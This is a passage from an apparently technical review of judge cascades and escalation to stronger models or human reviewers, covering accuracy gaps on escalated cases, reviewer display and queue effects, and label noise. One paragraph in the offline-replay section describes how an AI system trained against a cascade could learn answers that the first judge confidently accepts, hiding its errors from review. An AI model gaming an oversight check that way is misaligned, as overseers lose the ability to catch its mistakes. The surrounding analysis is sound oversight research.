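JEV had less to gain from GPT-6's reasoning on the other two benchmarks. Both judges scored 92.5% on RewardBench when JEV saw each pair once, and they were about a percentage point apart on HaluEval. A judge can usually settle these cases by reading the text closely, and JEV does that about as well as GPT-6. When JEV is still unsure, the case itself is more likely to be ambiguous, for example because two answers are similar in quality or a passage only partly supports a claim. GPT-6 was right on only about half of JEV's errors on RewardBench. On the escalated cases, it was 3 or 4 points more accurate than JEV on RewardBench and about 5 points more accurate on HaluEval, compared with 17 on JudgeBench. Some of the apparent difficulty on HaluEval also comes from wrong reference labels, which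 people found when they rechecked the disputed items.

The gap on JudgeBench was small partly because of complementary skill and partly because it could not have been large. GPT-6 was wrong on only 6.9% of all the pairs and JEV escalated 65% of the pairs, so by the e/p bound GPT-6's accuracy on the escalated pairs was at least 89.4%. The largest possible gap was therefore under 4 points. The actual gap was about half of the largest possible gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, and somewhat less than half on HaluEval.

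The escalated JudgeBench pairs were somewhat harder for GPT-6. It was wrong on about 20 of the 227 escalated pairs (about 9%) and on 4 of the 123 that JEV retained (about 3%), though these numbers are too small to be sure of the difference. The gap might be larger if a pipeline with the same two judges escalated only a tenth of such pairs.

A similar pattern appears in a follow-up test with RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how answers are written while keeping their content fixed. On 1,500 pairs where the worse answer was the more elaborate one, JEV was right on 76.6% and GPT-6 on 90.1%. With the threshold at 0.9, JEV would have escalated 52% of the pairs. The published counts imply that GPT-6 was right on about 86% of those, about 4 points below its accuracy on all 1,500. JEV struggles with these pairs mostly because it favors elaborate writing, a bias that GPT-6 hardly shares.

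The more serious problem was that JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs it kept, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one. GPT-6 would have been wrong on about 6% of the same pairs, so the cascade ended up a percentage point less accurate than GPT-6 alone. An organisation that checked only GPT-6's accuracy on escalated cases would have found a small gap and missed this loss.

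Because of these differences between benchmarks, the pooled gap of 15 points depends on the share of items that each benchmark supplied. HaluEval supplied 62%. If each benchmark had supplied a third, the same two judges would have produced a gap of 7 points, with GPT-6 scoring 91% overall and 84% on escalated cases.

But knowing the mix of benchmarks doesn't remove the error. If an organisation knew how many of its escalated cases came from each benchmark and applied GPT-6's accuracy on that benchmark to them, it would predict that GPT-6 was right on 90.8% of the escalated cases. That is even further from the actual 75.0% than the plain average is, because JEV escalates many JudgeBench pairs, on which GPT-6 scores well. The gap comes from which cases JEV escalates within each benchmark.

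### Cases that nearly every judge gets wrong

Li and colleagues also sorted the items by difficulty, using 13 other language models as judges. An item counts as harder if more of the 13 got it wrong, so neither JEV nor GPT-6 affects this measure. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 scored 99.7%. On the 311 items that at least 10 got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%.

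GPT-6 outperformed JEV only on items between these extremes. It led by 13 points on the items that three to five of the other judges missed, and by 15 points on those that six to nine missed. Escalation therefore helps on moderately hard cases, but not on the easiest, where there is nothing to correct, or on the hardest, where GPT-6 was no better than JEV.

A score of 9.6% is far below the 50% or so that random guessing would get on these items, which have only two possible verdicts. Difficulty alone would push a judge toward 50%. A judge scores far below that only if it consistently prefers the wrong answer or if the reference labels are often wrong. Li and colleagues regard many of these labels as questionable. Choosing items that most judges missed also selects for both wrong labels and items where judges consistently prefer the wrong answer.

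The 311 items are 6% of the total but account for about 281 of GPT-6's 484 errors. A stronger judge's accuracy on escalated cases can therefore depend heavily on how many such items the deferral rule sends it. Low confidence doesn't distinguish such items from the moderately hard cases where a second opinion helps.

### Scoring students' explanations

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, ran the same kind of experiment on educational scoring at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. High-school students had answered a mathematics problem and then explained their reasoning to a chatbot. For each conversation, a model decided whether the student had met a stated criterion, such as showing that they understood a concept. The 2,100 decisions covered seven criteria, and the reference label for each decision was the majority verdict of three expert raters.

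Burleigh tested a small and a large model from each of three companies. The small model gave a verdict and then a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that verdict was to be correct. Both models scored all 2,100 decisions, and the large model's input never included the small model's output.

The study does report how the second stage did on escalated cases, but as Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy. Kappa measures agreement with the reference labels after allowing for the agreement one would expect by chance:

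kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Small model → large model | Escalated | Large model's kappa on all decisions | Large model's kappa on escalated decisions | Small model's kappa on escalated decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 990 (47%) | 0.770 | 0.669 | 0.502 |
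| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 (7%) | 0.819 | 0.471 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 263 (13%) | 0.810 | 0.513 | 0.250 |

All three large models agreed with the experts much less on the escalated decisions than on the full set. As with JEV and GPT-6, the drop was largest where the small model escalated least, but there were only three pairs, each with different models, so the escalation rate may not be the cause. The large models still did better than the small ones on every escalated set, so escalation was useful in all three pipelines.

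These results confirm that there is a gap but don't give its size in percentage points, because kappa depends on how the labels divide between the two verdicts. At 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.8 if the proportion of students who met the criterion and the proportion the model passed were both 50%, but only 0.44 if both were 10%. A quarter of the students in the full set met their criterion, and the study doesn't report the proportion among the escalated decisions. A different balance of labels could therefore account for part of the fall in kappa, or accuracy could have fallen by more than the kappas suggest. Kappa also can't be used in the formula for composite error, because the kappa of a whole set isn't the weighted average of the kappas of its parts.

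For the Claude pair, the overall figures reveal little about Opus's accuracy on the escalated decisions. Opus was wrong on 7.1% of all decisions and Haiku escalated 6.6% of them, so Opus's overall accuracy of 92.9% is compatible with its being wrong on every escalated decision. Its kappa of 0.471 on those decisions rules that out. The cascade's kappa was 0.802, against 0.819 for Opus alone, and the difference was within sampling error. Those two kappas show that the pipeline worked about as well as Opus, but not that Opus was as reliable on the escalated decisions as it was overall.

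### Studies that report only the total

Many cascade studies compare the whole cascade with the stronger model alone. This comparison says nothing about the accuracy gap, because the cascade and the stronger model give the same verdict on every escalated case. Those cases cancel, which leaves

cascade accuracy − stronger judge's overall accuracy = (1 − p) × (weaker judge's accuracy on retained cases − stronger judge's accuracy on retained cases).

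For JEV and GPT-6, the right-hand side is 0.77 × (94.7% − 94.4%), or 0.2 percentage points. The result would be the same whether GPT-6 had been right on 95% or 40% of the escalated cases.

Rafe and Das (2026) prove a version of this relation in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They study automated decision gates, where a program asks a model to choose among fixed options and acts on the choice with no person involved. One test set had 2,000 decisions from synthetic workflows such as invoice processing and security incidents. Another, CLINC-150, had 600 requests to a virtual assistant, and the model had to match each request to one of 150 intents. The first stages were JEV and several open models with the same kind of interface.

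Most of the cascades were no more accurate than the better of their two stages. When the second stage was JEV or Gemma-4-31B, an open language model, the largest gain was 1.3 points, and no gain was clearly larger than sampling error. Two cascades with other second stages showed clear gains, but both were still less accurate than JEV alone. One of these gains, of 5.3 points, was partly due to formatting. That cascade's second stage, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the option's code followed by its description in 160 of 600 replies, and the scoring rules treated such replies as unreadable.

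These results are unsurprising given the theorem. When a reasonably good first stage is confident, the second stage is nearly always right too, so the first stage has little room to do better. JEV and GPT-6 showed the same pattern. Where JEV's confidence was exactly 1, they were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. In practice, most cascades help by providing the same accuracy at a lower cost. On CLINC-150, one small open model escalated 30% of the requests to Gemma and matched Gemma's 94.2% accuracy at 37% of its cost.

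Rafe and Das report the accuracy of each stage alone and of the cascade, along with the escalation rate, but their results tables don't give the second stage's accuracy on escalated decisions. The totals put only loose bounds on it. For example, the same small model was right on about 518 of the 600 requests, and the cascade was right on 556 when the small model escalated 150 of them to JEV. JEV must therefore have been right on about 38 more of the escalated requests than the small model was.

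That could have happened in different ways. If all 82 of the small model's errors were among the 150 escalated requests, the small model was right on 68 of them and JEV on 106, or 71%. If only 38 of its errors were there, JEV was right on all 150. Both possibilities fit every total in the table, including JEV's 91.3% on the full set. JEV's accuracy on the escalated requests could therefore be about 20 points below its full-set accuracy or about 9 points above it. Rafe and Das have released the individual answers, so the actual figure can be computed.

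The tests on corrupted images have the same limitation. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* reports the accuracy of the cascade and of each model on all the images, but not the large model's accuracy on the images it received. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the large model was right on 94.1% and the small model sent it about half, so it must have been right on at least 88% of those. For corrupted images, the paper uses the large model's accuracy on all the images to judge whether the large model was still a useful fallback. That figure can overstate its accuracy on the images it receives if the small model still sends it the harder ones.

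When the images got worse gradually over a sequence of 30 frames, the small model escalated fewer of them (between 34% and 39% on CIFAR-10, down from about 50% on clean images). The cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. Its verdicts also changed less from frame to frame, so the pipeline would have looked more stable while making more mistakes. Escalations fell because the small model had become confident about images it could no longer classify reliably, so a drop in escalations does not always mean that the cases have become easier.

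### What offline replay cannot show

Replay reconstructs a pipeline from verdicts that the judges gave separately, so it is accurate only if each judge would give the same verdicts in use. This is a reasonable assumption for models that handle every request independently. When Li and colleagues ran the cascade live on 510 of the same pairs, it matched the replay's choice to accept or escalate on 98.6% of them. The assumption is weaker for other pipelines, such as those in which the second judge sees the first one's verdict. Seeing that verdict gives the second judge more information, but may also lead it to repeat the first judge's mistakes. Replay can't show which effect is larger, because the second judge gave its verdicts without seeing the first one's.

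The stronger judge, GPT-6, used low reasoning effort on every item in the replay. A pipeline that sends it only a quarter of the workload could let it reason longer on each case, which might narrow the gap on mathematics and code but would help less with ambiguous questions. Testing this would require running the escalated cases again at higher reasoning effort.

Replay also can't detect whether an AI system would adapt to the cascade, because the benchmark answers were written before the experiment began. A system that developers train against a cascade's verdicts could learn to produce answers that the first judge accepts with confidence. JEV's errors on elaborately written wrong answers suggest one way this could happen. The system's mistakes would then move into the retained cases, which aren't counted in the stronger judge's accuracy on escalated cases.

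Replay is least informative about human reviewers. Earlier cases don't affect a model that judges each item in a separate request, but they can affect a person, who may become tired, lose practice with ordinary cases, or start to expect that anything escalated must be a violation. A reviewer's verdicts on a mixed set of cases might therefore differ from those they would give on the same cases after a day of seeing only escalated ones.

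## Experiments in which people decide the escalated cases

Human verdicts cost more than a model's, so researchers less often collect them on cases that a pipeline would never have sent to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind did collect them in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had both an AI model and people check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given its users.

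### Better on the escalated cases, worse overall

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and called the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The AI's verdict was the majority verdict of the remaining runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with the majority.

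The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, an online platform that recruits study participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings, and the majority rating counted as the human verdict. The reference labels came from a separate group of trained fact-checkers, three of whom judged each sentence.

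The simulated pipeline kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority's verdict for the other 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. The figures below for retained sentences are calculated from the published ones.

| | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| Escalated | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
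| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The human majority was 9 points less accurate on the escalated sentences than on the full set. The combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, while the naive estimate was about 90.6%. The naive estimate may be too high by more than this, because an appendix to the study reports 84.7% accuracy for the same majority votes on the full set, which would make the accuracy gap 13 points and the naive estimate 91.2%.

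People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences it escalated. An organisation that compared only the two benchmark scores would expect people to get about 20 fewer of the 280 escalated sentences right than the AI, and might leave people out of the pipeline. People got about 30 more right. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on these sentences because it escalated the ones it was uncertain about, while people found only some of them unusually hard. Sending people a random 15% of the sentences instead would have lowered the pipeline's accuracy to about 86.7%, below that of the AI alone.

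The study compares people only with the AI rater that was already unsure, so it doesn't show that people would beat a different AI model on the same 280 sentences. Testing this would require running the other model on those sentences, because its benchmark score could be misleading in the same way.

Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences. This method favours thresholds where people happened to do well, so the 71.3% may be slightly too high and the gap slightly too small. They also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. If raters chose it more often on hard sentences, part of the gap would come from raters admitting uncertainty, which a real pipeline could handle by asking someone else.

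### What the reviewer sees

The AI rater searches for evidence before giving a verdict, so a pipeline can pass that evidence to the human reviewer. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of doing this with a group that got no assistance, with about 72 raters in each of the ten groups. The accuracies below are for individual raters on the 280 escalated sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

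| What raters saw from the AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of assistance that clearly raised accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but it also led many of them to accept its mistakes. Search results alone made little difference, with raters 68.7% accurate. Raters shown one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate were 64.9% accurate, not clearly different from unassisted raters. Perhaps this was because they had twice as much text to read as in any other version.

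The best form of assistance depends on how often the AI is right. According to the table, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence gains about 7 points when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong, so the full display is better only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the escalated ones. If the effects were the same on other sentences, the full display would be better for people who check everything, and the evidence alone would be better for people who check only escalations. Jain and colleagues report that the most helpful form on the full set was not the most helpful on the escalated sentences. An organisation that chose its reviewers' display by testing it on a general benchmark could therefore choose one that makes them less accurate on the escalated cases they review.

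The researchers offered other raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right, but this did not solve the problem. Unassisted accuracy on the escalated sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference within sampling error. The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, where their accuracy was 67.1% with it and 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes even with the bonus.

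### How practice changed the results

After the comparison of displays, Jain and colleagues collected enough additional ratings with the evidence display to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the escalated sentences, and the whole pipeline was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when it used the original unassisted votes. The researchers acknowledge that practice could also have helped, since they had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before.

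A final round tested this by having a more experienced group rate all 1,918 sentences, with and without assistance. Practice raised unassisted individuals' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% in the original round to 82.7%, but their accuracy on the escalated sentences was 74.1%, still about 9 points lower.

Seeing the evidence no longer helped these raters. With majority votes, the pipeline was right on 90.3% of sentences when people worked unassisted and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. The display that added reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the escalated sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A reviewer's accuracy measured in the first week of a deployment, and the choice of display, may therefore be out of date a few months later.

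Raters in the final round had more experience than those in the display comparison, but they also saw a different set of sentences. The display comparison included only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, whereas the final round included the full set. Unassisted accuracy on the same 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, and some of that increase could have come from judging them among easier ones. The study can't separate this effect from practice, because no group of equally experienced raters judged only the difficult sentences.

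### When the queue changes the reviewer

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran a separate experiment that varied the mix of cases directly. They first showed that deferral rules can produce very uneven queues. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. The methods deferred about 10% of all the images, but between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. In another test, the models sorted photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When the researchers removed most of the training examples of one class, that class grew from about half of the deferred images to about 90% under two of the methods and 67% under the third. A model that has seen few examples of a class tends to be less confident about it, and so defers more of it.

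The researchers then recruited people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 226 of them. Each person classified 150 galaxy images that one of the methods had deferred. The share of images showing smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All three groups' images came from the same two pools of 135, so the classes were about equally difficult for each group. Participants did not know the proportions and received no feedback. The reference labels were the majority votes of the volunteers who had originally classified the galaxies.

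The figures marked "about" are calculated from the group averages.

| Images in the queue | Smooth images right | Non-smooth images right | All images right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

In both uneven queues, people were less accurate on the common class and more accurate on the rare one than in the even queue. Because the common class made up 90% of their work, their overall accuracy was about 10 points lower. They were only slightly worse at telling the galaxies apart. With the two classes weighted equally, accuracy was 75% in the even queue, 74% in the mostly smooth one and 72% in the mostly non-smooth one.

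Reweighting benchmark accuracies to match the mix of cases in the queue already failed for GPT-6, and it fails here for a different reason. It assumes that a reviewer has a fixed chance of being right on each kind of case, but that chance changed with the mix. The accuracies from the even queue would predict 73% for the mostly smooth queue and 77% for the mostly non-smooth one, but the actual figures were 65% and 66%. Calculating the accuracy gap as a covariance involves a similar assumption, that the stronger overseer's correctness on a case doesn't depend on which other cases arrive. The calculation still describes any one queue, but a score collected on a mixed set no longer shows how accurate the reviewer would be in a particular queue.

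Fatigue doesn't explain the result, because accuracy did not change over the 150 images in any group. People in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment did better on the rare class, the opposite of what earlier research on visual search would have predicted. Airport screeners become more likely to miss dangerous objects when those objects are rare, and the paper cites similar findings from breast cancer screening.

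They suggest that participants expected a more even split and distrusted long runs of identical answers, as students sometimes do when the same option keeps being correct on a multiple-choice test. The averages fit this explanation. In the queue that was 90% smooth, participants called only about 57% of the images smooth. With the accuracies of the even-queue group, they would have called about 67% smooth. In the uneven queues, a switch to the other answer was also more likely to be wrong if it followed a long run of identical answers. Long runs had no such effect in the even queue.

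Pesenti and colleagues caution that this analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause. The instructions may have contributed, since everyone saw six examples of each class before starting and could have taken this as a hint that the classes were equally common. Reviewers who know the usual proportions, or who find out when they are wrong, might react differently. The experiment also had no group that judged images the model had kept, so it measures the effect of the mix but not the accuracy gap. An uneven queue made people worse on the common class here but on the rare one in visual search, so an organisation can't safely guess how its own reviewers will respond and has to test them on a queue with the same mix as the real one.

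The test should also give reviewers the same information they would have at work. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the AI had deferred an image and whether they saw its prediction. They reported that seeing the prediction anchored participants' judgement and affected their performance.

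*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI system could withhold predictions, clinicians were misled less by wrong AI advice but missed more of the cases they were supposed to catch (false negatives). They also rated their cases as slightly more difficult, at an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 when they worked without AI. The increase in false negatives would matter to a pipeline meant to catch dangerous cases, even if overall accuracy improved.

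A reviewer's accuracy can depend on how many cases they have already judged as well as on what the cases contain. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a deferral rule that assumes a person's accuracy rises at first, as they learn the task, and later falls as they tire. Each escalation then affects how well the person will judge later ones, so the rule may leave a hard case with the AI if the reviewer is too tired to help. If people do tire in this way, a test of 50 cases in the morning would not measure their accuracy at the end of a shift, whichever deferral rule is used.

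### Second opinions in breast pathology

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used real diagnoses to simulate several ways in which doctors ask colleagues about difficult cases. The diagnoses came from an earlier study in which 115 American pathologists each examined slides from 60 of 240 breast biopsies. They sorted the biopsies into four categories: benign without atypia, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three experienced breast pathologists had examined every case independently and then agreed on a reference diagnosis.

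The simulation combined the diagnoses of every possible set of three pathologists who had read the same slide. If a case received a second opinion and the first two pathologists disagreed, a third pathologist's diagnosis settled it by majority. If all three disagreed, the middle category on the severity scale became the final diagnosis.

| Cases that received a second opinion | Final diagnosis wrong |
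| --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% |
| All | 18.1% |
| Those where the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it | 19.2% |
| Those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |

Pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings. Getting one whenever they wanted it or policy required it gave more than four fifths of the improvement from getting second opinions on every reading. Most American laboratories with a policy on second opinions require them for invasive cancer, but getting them only for those diagnoses made no clear difference. That rule escalated the diagnoses with the most serious consequences rather than those most likely to be wrong. Individual pathologists already agreed with the reference diagnosis on 96% of the invasive cases, so there was little to correct.

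These simulations differ from a cascade in which a stronger overseer's verdict replaces the weaker one's. The second pathologist came from the same group as the first in most of the strategies, and the improvement came from voting. Expertise added to the improvement, and the error rate was 14.3% when pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week gave all the opinions.

Voting helped least on the atypia cases, which the whole group found difficult. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of them, and under every strategy, more than 34% were still misclassified. Atypia cases made up 30% of the slides but almost two thirds of the single pathologists' errors. Pathologists were also most likely to want a second opinion when they had diagnosed atypia, so they tended to ask for help with the kind of case on which their colleagues were least reliable. A second pathologist's average accuracy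 of about 75% would therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on those requests.

The 75% and the error rates in the table do not describe ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included a higher proportion of difficult cases than a laboratory would normally see. Tosteson, Yang and colleagues (2018) later analysed the same pathologists' diagnoses for the American health system and estimated that 92.2% of biopsies would receive the reference diagnosis without a second opinion. Changing the mix of cases thus lowers the error rate from 24.7% to 7.8%. The 7.8% may be inexact, because the pathologists made their diagnoses while reading a set in which 30% of the slides showed atypia, and they might judge the same slides differently in a laboratory where atypia is much rarer.

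## When the reference labels are wrong on hard cases

Every accuracy gap reported so far depends on reference labels, which can be wrong. A vague question, or a passage that only partly supports a claim, makes the weaker overseer unsure and a labelling mistake more likely. Wrong labels therefore tend to be more common among escalated cases. If the stronger overseer gives a correct verdict but the label is wrong, the verdict counts as an error, so the overseer's measured accuracy on escalated cases can be too low.

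### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the overseer is right with probability a, and the label is wrong with probability h, whether or not the overseer is right. The verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h.

An overseer that is 90% accurate scores 88.4% if 2% of the labels are wrong and 78% if 15% are wrong. If the label error rate is 2% for the whole workload and 15% for escalated cases, the overseer appears 10.4 points less accurate on escalated cases, even though its true accuracy is the same on both.

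Usually some of the gap is real. If the same overseer is only 80% accurate on the escalated cases, it scores 71% there and the measured gap is 17.4 points, when the true gap is 10. Writing h′ for the label error rate on escalated cases, and a and h for the whole workload,

measured gap = (1 − 2h′) × true gap + (h′ − h)(2a − 1).

In the example, these terms are 7 and 10.4 points. Label noise adds a false gap, and it also shrinks the real one because it pulls every score toward 50%.

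Solving the formula for a gives (measured accuracy − h) / (1 − 2h), but the answer is very sensitive to h. A score of 75% on escalated cases corresponds to a true accuracy of 81% if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 92% if 20% are.

Label errors often run mostly in one direction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a more general formula, in which the measured rate is f + (t − f) × the true rate. The chance that a correct verdict is scored as correct is t, and the chance that a wrong verdict is scored as correct is f. The paper estimates both from a small set with trusted labels. In an audit described in *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked 3,768 labels that an AI judge had given to answers from 12 systems. Of the 294 labels they found wrong, 293 had marked a correct answer as wrong, so the labels understated average accuracy by 7.7 points.

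The direction can also reverse if the overseer and the labeller make the same mistakes. If j is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then with two possible verdicts

measured accuracy = a − h + 2j.

The score is too high whenever the overseer is wrong on more than half of the mislabelled cases. If the overseer's true accuracy (a) is 90% and 15% of the cases are mislabelled (h), the score is 75% if the overseer and labeller never err together, 78% if their errors are independent, and 95% if the labeller also makes every mistake the overseer makes. They could share mistakes if a closely related model wrote the labels, or if the same persuasive answer misled both.

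### Where wrong labels collect

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models normally match a correct label more often than weaker ones. The method flags an item when the answers better fit the opposite pattern. It flagged 5% of the items it analysed. An AI model that weighed several strong models' judgments classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But strong models can also agree on an attractive wrong answer, which produces the same pattern, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review the item.

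Land and Bikel's flags were unevenly spread. They covered under 1% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, 10% of its difficult chat pairs, 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions and 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. The RM-Bench chat pairs set a short answer against a detailed one containing a planted error, and a reader may reasonably think that the detail outweighs the error. In Li and colleagues' sample, GPT-6 scored 77.4% on hard chat pairs and 96.6% on hard mathematics pairs, where Land and Bikel flagged only 3%. Some of the difference between GPT-6's two scores may come from the labels.

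Wrong reference labels can even change which of two candidate overseers ranks higher. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. On ImageNet with corrected labels, a smaller model overtook a larger one if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. A deferral rule that disproportionately escalates mislabelled cases also raises their prevalence among the cases used to compare overseers.

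But some wrong labels are on cases the weaker overseer retains. If somebody mislabels an easy case, the weaker overseer will be confident in the right answer, and the case will count as one of its mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of language models relabel samples from four datasets about factual consistency. Two experts then judged every item on which the models and the original label disagreed, without seeing either answer. The study found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. Where the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, over two thirds of the labels were wrong.

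### Rechecking JEV and GPT-6

Li and colleagues checked the labels behind their own comparison on a subset of 990 items. JEV, GPT-6 or both contradicted the label on 163 of these. A member of the research team judged all 163, plus 20 controls on which both models had matched the label, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. The judge could answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell. The table groups those three answers as "undecided".

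| Benchmark (items) | Models disagreed: human sided with GPT-6 / JEV / undecided | Both contradicted the label: human sided with models / label / undecided | GPT-6's accuracy before and after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench (350) | 57 / 1 / 11 | 1 / 4 / 10 | 93.1%, 93.7% |
| RewardBench (400) | 17 / 5 / 7 | 5 / 4 / 5 | 93.5%, 95.2% |
| HaluEval (240) | 8 / 2 / 0 | 24 / 1 / 1 | 86.7%, 98.3% |

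(The 93.5% is calculated from the published counts.)

On HaluEval, the evidence did not support the label on 24 of the 26 items that both models were marked wrong on. In 23 of those 24, an answer was labelled fabricated although the evidence supported it. Correcting the labels cut GPT-6's errors from 32 to 4 and JEV's from 30 to 10, which put GPT-6 ahead.

Wrong labels probably account for a large part of HaluEval's 24-point accuracy gap. If GPT-6's corrected error rate of 1.7% held for all 3,000 HaluEval items, of which JEV escalated 17%, then by the e/p bound GPT-6's accuracy on the escalated items would be at least 90%, and the gap would be at most about 8 points. This correction alone would reduce the gap for the three benchmarks combined from 15 points to 9 or less. Four errors are too few to make these limits precise, and if the true error rate were twice as high, the HaluEval limit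 would double.

The composite figure changes too. Of the 198 apparent mistakes JEV made on retained cases, 171 came from HaluEval, and if the pattern in the subset holds, many of those were correct verdicts.

On JudgeBench, by contrast, the adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 disagreements and with JEV on only one, so label noise does not explain GPT-6's lead there.

Bad labels don't necessarily account for most of the remaining errors on a benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised items from fifteen benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity, and leading models still failed some elementary mathematics problems. The old label errors had made these failures harder to see.

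### What a single adjudicator can settle

One careful person can settle a case that has a checkable answer. Li and colleagues' adjudicator could use reference material, calculators and code. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 27 disagreements and with JEV on none, a gap large enough that a few mistakes would not reverse it.

Reference labels for preferences between chat answers are less reliable. The protocol called for a second human reader, but the researchers instead used an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, to flag items for another look. It agreed with the first reader on 93% of the HaluEval items, 84% of the JudgeBench items and only 58% of the RewardBench items. An author settled the 39 items on which the two disagreed. Another person might have settled the 29 RewardBench disagreements quite differently.

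The larger limitation is that the adjudicator saw only the disputed items and 20 controls. If JEV, GPT-6 and the label were all wrong in the same way, the item was not disputed, so only the controls could have revealed the error. The adjudicator agreed with the labels on 18 controls and was undecided on the other two. But if 10% of the labels on undisputed items were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in eight. The corrected accuracies could therefore be too high.

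Medical researchers call this design discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect one and use a third test to resolve the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that discrepancy analysis is usually not recommended because it produces biased estimates. Modified versions also retest some of the cases on which the first two tests agree. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older one in 31. The researchers did not change any results based on the third test, because it had its own sources of error and they had run it only on disputed samples.

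### Choosing a reference for the top tier

Checking a weaker overseer is relatively easy because the stronger one can supply the reference labels. When the stronger overseer is the best judge available, scoring it against a less reliable judge marks some of its correct answers as wrong. An overseer that is 95% accurate scores only 86% against a reference that is 90% accurate, if their errors are independent.

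A panel can be more reliable than any of its members. If three experts are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong on only 6% of cases. The experts have to judge each case before seeing the overseer's verdict or one another's. Panels also take a lot of labor, and the *LazyMem* audit required over 11,000 individual readings for one benchmark. As with the atypia biopsies, voting helps least on the most difficult cases. If each expert is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. Adding members also doesn't correct a misconception that the experts share.

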